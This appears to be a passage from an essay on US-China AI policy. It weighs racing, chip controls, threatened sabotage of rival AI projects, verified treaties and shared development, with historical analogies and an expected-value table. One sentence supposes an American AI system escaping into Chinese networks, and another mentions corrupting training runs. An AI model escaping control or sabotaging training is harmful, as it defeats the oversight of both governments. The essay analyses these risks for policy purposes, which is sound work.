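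Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks each of his proposals happens to benefit Anthropic. Karpf's best argument is that evaluators working inside Anthropic may not be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because governments can fine banks. An evaluator at Anthropic would have no legal power, would earn a fraction of what the engineers at the next desk earn, and may soon apply for a job there. This reminds Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. If Americans doubt that such evaluators are independent, Chinese officials have even less reason to rely on them.

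### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists want each country to prevent the other from winning. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which a state would disable a rival's AI project if it seemed about to give the rival dominance. The state could start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the fear of such attacks will stop the race, but Katzke and Futerman consider that fear one of the race's main dangers.

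A government can adopt this policy without believing that its rival has benign values. It does need to believe that the rival would rather give up a project than fight over it, and it must be able to see what the rival is building and damage it.

Nuclear deterrence concerns an obvious act, the launch of a missile, but a bid for AI dominance might look like ordinary commercial progress until very late. A nervous government could therefore attack too soon, perhaps because a chief executive had exaggerated a company's progress to investors. If the rival meant no harm, the attacker would have started a needless war. A malevolent rival might respond by hiding its work, as Saddam Hussein did when he started a larger, secret nuclear programme after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Sabotage also merely delays the problem, because the damaged country can rebuild. The threat of further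 sabotage would have to last for as long as superintelligence is possible.

### Why a verified treaty needs so little goodwill

Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear weapons by treaty while each kept thousands of warheads for use against the other. Neither needed to admire the other's goals, because each preferred mutual restraint to catastrophe and could check well enough that the other was complying. An AI treaty would likewise require only that the survival claim holds, meaning that people on both sides want humanity to continue, and that both sides believe the danger is real. A Communist who hopes for world revolution and a nationalist who hopes for American supremacy could both sign it, since neither would achieve his goal if AI killed everyone.

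Researchers have suggested checking such a treaty mainly through chips, which are easier to count than ideas. The process might work as follows:

1. Each country declares every data centre above an agreed size.
2. Inspectors count the chips there and compare the totals with manufacturers' records.
3. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites, using satellite images and electricity use.
4. At declared sites, inspectors sample records of what the chips have been doing, to detect forbidden training.

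The inspectors can miss some violations as long as they catch any serious one before it succeeds. Suppose a secret project would take nine months to reach superintelligence and inspectors would need three months to discover it. The other country would then have six months to protest, resume its own work or threaten force. If better methods cut the project to two months, the same inspectors would discover it too late. A treaty that worked in 2027 could therefore fail in 2030 even if nobody had become more dishonest.

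Verification could fail in other ways. A finished model fits on a few drives, so a country could hide a copy of one it had promised to delete. As methods improve, developers may be able to train dangerous models on fewer chips than the treaty covers. Even a sincere government might keep inspectors out to protect its secrets. If diplomats settle for promises because checking is too hard, the result could resemble the Soviet biological weapons programme, which expanded under a treaty without inspections.

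One proposal is for countries to first build the ability to monitor and halt dangerous AI work, and decide later whether to halt it. This would give them time to find out whether the checks worked before anyone relied on them.

In a post on the AI Impacts blog, the author asks why the heads of the leading American companies treat a mutual pause as hopeless when they say AI could kill everyone. The author concedes that they would need China's leader, but asks whether none of them has his phone number. A call wouldn't solve the problem of verification, but the author is right that people often declare an agreement impossible before anyone has seriously tried to negotiate. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made a more modest case for using the two governments' September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

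### What Trump and Xi agreed

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the announcement didn't define an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

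Such a channel requires little trust. If an American system escapes into Chinese networks, both governments benefit if Beijing learns quickly that nobody sent it. But Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Either phrase could easily describe an international inspectorate.

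The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the results differently. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs recounts. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither agreement. It reports Xi saying, as he had for months, that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

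Xinhua's longer Chinese report adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". In the same report, Xi said "artificial intelligence", although the White House had announced in September that both leaders would use Trump's term. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason not to treat one government's account of an agreement as the other's promise. There may also be understandings that Beijing prefers not to publicise.

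Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the military agreement covers little of what people fear. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A person in charge might stop a machine from starting a war by mistake but would not stop a government that wanted the war, since it could keep the agreement by having an officer give the order.

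Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Bessent said after the trip that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. By early December neither government appeared to have published a text of the guardrails. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

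### Who holds power after a safety agreement

A treaty can prevent an accident but still leave both countries afraid of what happens when it ends. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships to a ratio of 5:5:3. Battleships were hard to hide, and the agreement saved all three countries a lot of money. But it did not settle who would dominate the Pacific. Japan withdrew at the end of 1936 and attacked Pearl Harbor five years later.

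An agreement to develop superintelligence slowly has the same weakness. One country will eventually build it and, if it works, may gain a decisive strategic advantage. Good inspectors could confirm that the system was safe to switch on without learning what its owners planned to do with it. A country that expected its rival to finish first would then have good reason to leave the treaty shortly before that happened. A permanent ban would avoid this, but both sides would have to give up the cures and wealth that superintelligence could bring, as well as the chance of conquest, and inspections would have to continue indefinitely.

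### Shared development

If both countries had the same AI, neither would win the race. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research organisation, the author points out that a country can give away software, unlike a warhead, and still have it. An American company could send its best model to China at almost no cost, and a Chinese company could do the same in return, so whichever side was behind could catch up at once. The author calls a simple promise to share "naive", but sharing would remove the advantage that makes racing attractive.

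Sharing models requires more trust than any of the other policies. Each government has to believe that the other will use a very powerful system acceptably, towards its own citizens as well as foreigners. It also has to believe that the other is sharing its best model. Equal models would not guarantee equal power, because the country with more chips could run more copies. If the danger is that terrorists or careless officials will misuse a model, giving it to a second country increases that danger.

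A joint laboratory would make cheating harder, because each side's engineers could watch the other's. The two governments would still have to agree on what the AI would be for and who could give it orders. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the Americans would have given up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side feared being weaker during the transition, and the plan failed.

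### What each mistake would cost

| Policy | What its supporters must believe about the rival | Cost if the rival is better than they think | Cost if the rival is worse than they think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Its victory would be terrible | A needless risk of disaster | Little from the misjudgement itself, though the rival may attack first |
| Chip controls | Its lead would be dangerous, through malice or carelessness | Lost trade and goodwill, and chips that are harder to count | The controls delay it but don't stop it |
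| Managed pace among democracies | It would exploit a slowdown longer than their lead | They resume too early and lose time for safety work | It overtakes them in secret |
| Threatened sabotage | It would back down | A war over a harmless project | It hides the project or fights |
| Verified treaty | It wants to avoid catastrophe | Unnecessary inspections and delayed benefits | It cheats and wins |
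| Shared development | It would use power tolerably | Almost none | A hostile government has the best AI |

Smaller measures such as an incident channel, outside evaluators with legal powers and research on verification would be useful against a hostile rival and do little harm if the rival were friendly. Better security at AI companies is nearly as safe a choice, since even a country that trusted Beijing would not want criminals to steal its models.

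For the larger choices, the earlier worked example of racing and restraint gives a rough idea of the stakes. The payoffs are the same, and restraint again carries a 10% risk of disaster and a 50% chance of winning. Suppose racing raises the risk to 30% and the chance of winning to 80%, or to 60% if the rival speeds up too. A verified slowdown would cut the risk to 3% and leave the chance of winning at 50%.

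| Policy | Value if the rival means well (enmity 0) | Value if its victory is as bad as a disaster (enmity 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, and the rival doesn't respond | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Racing, and the rival speeds up | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Restraint alone | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Verified slowdown that both keep | 0.97 | 0.49 |

A government that raced against a well-meaning rival would lose 0.20 compared with restraint, all of it from a greater risk of catastrophe. A government that held back against a hostile rival would lose 0.11 compared with racing, if the rival would not have sped up in response to a race. With these numbers, racing is better than restraint only if the government is at least 65% sure that the rival is hostile. If the rival would speed up, racing is worse whether the rival is hostile or well-meaning.

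The slowdown does better than restraint in both columns, but the gain is small against a hostile rival. That gain would disappear if the rival had about a 7% chance of cheating undetected and winning. Even if nobody cheated, racing against a hostile rival that didn't respond would be worth more than the slowdown, because a safety treaty leaves that rival an even chance of winning.

Limits on what the winner could do would help much more. If they reduced the harm of a hostile rival's victory from 1 to 0.3, the slowdown would be worth 0.82 instead of 0.49. The two governments might, for example, agree to leave each other's nuclear deterrents alone and to give outsiders a say in how the first superintelligence is used. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such promises, and nobody has worked out how to make them binding.
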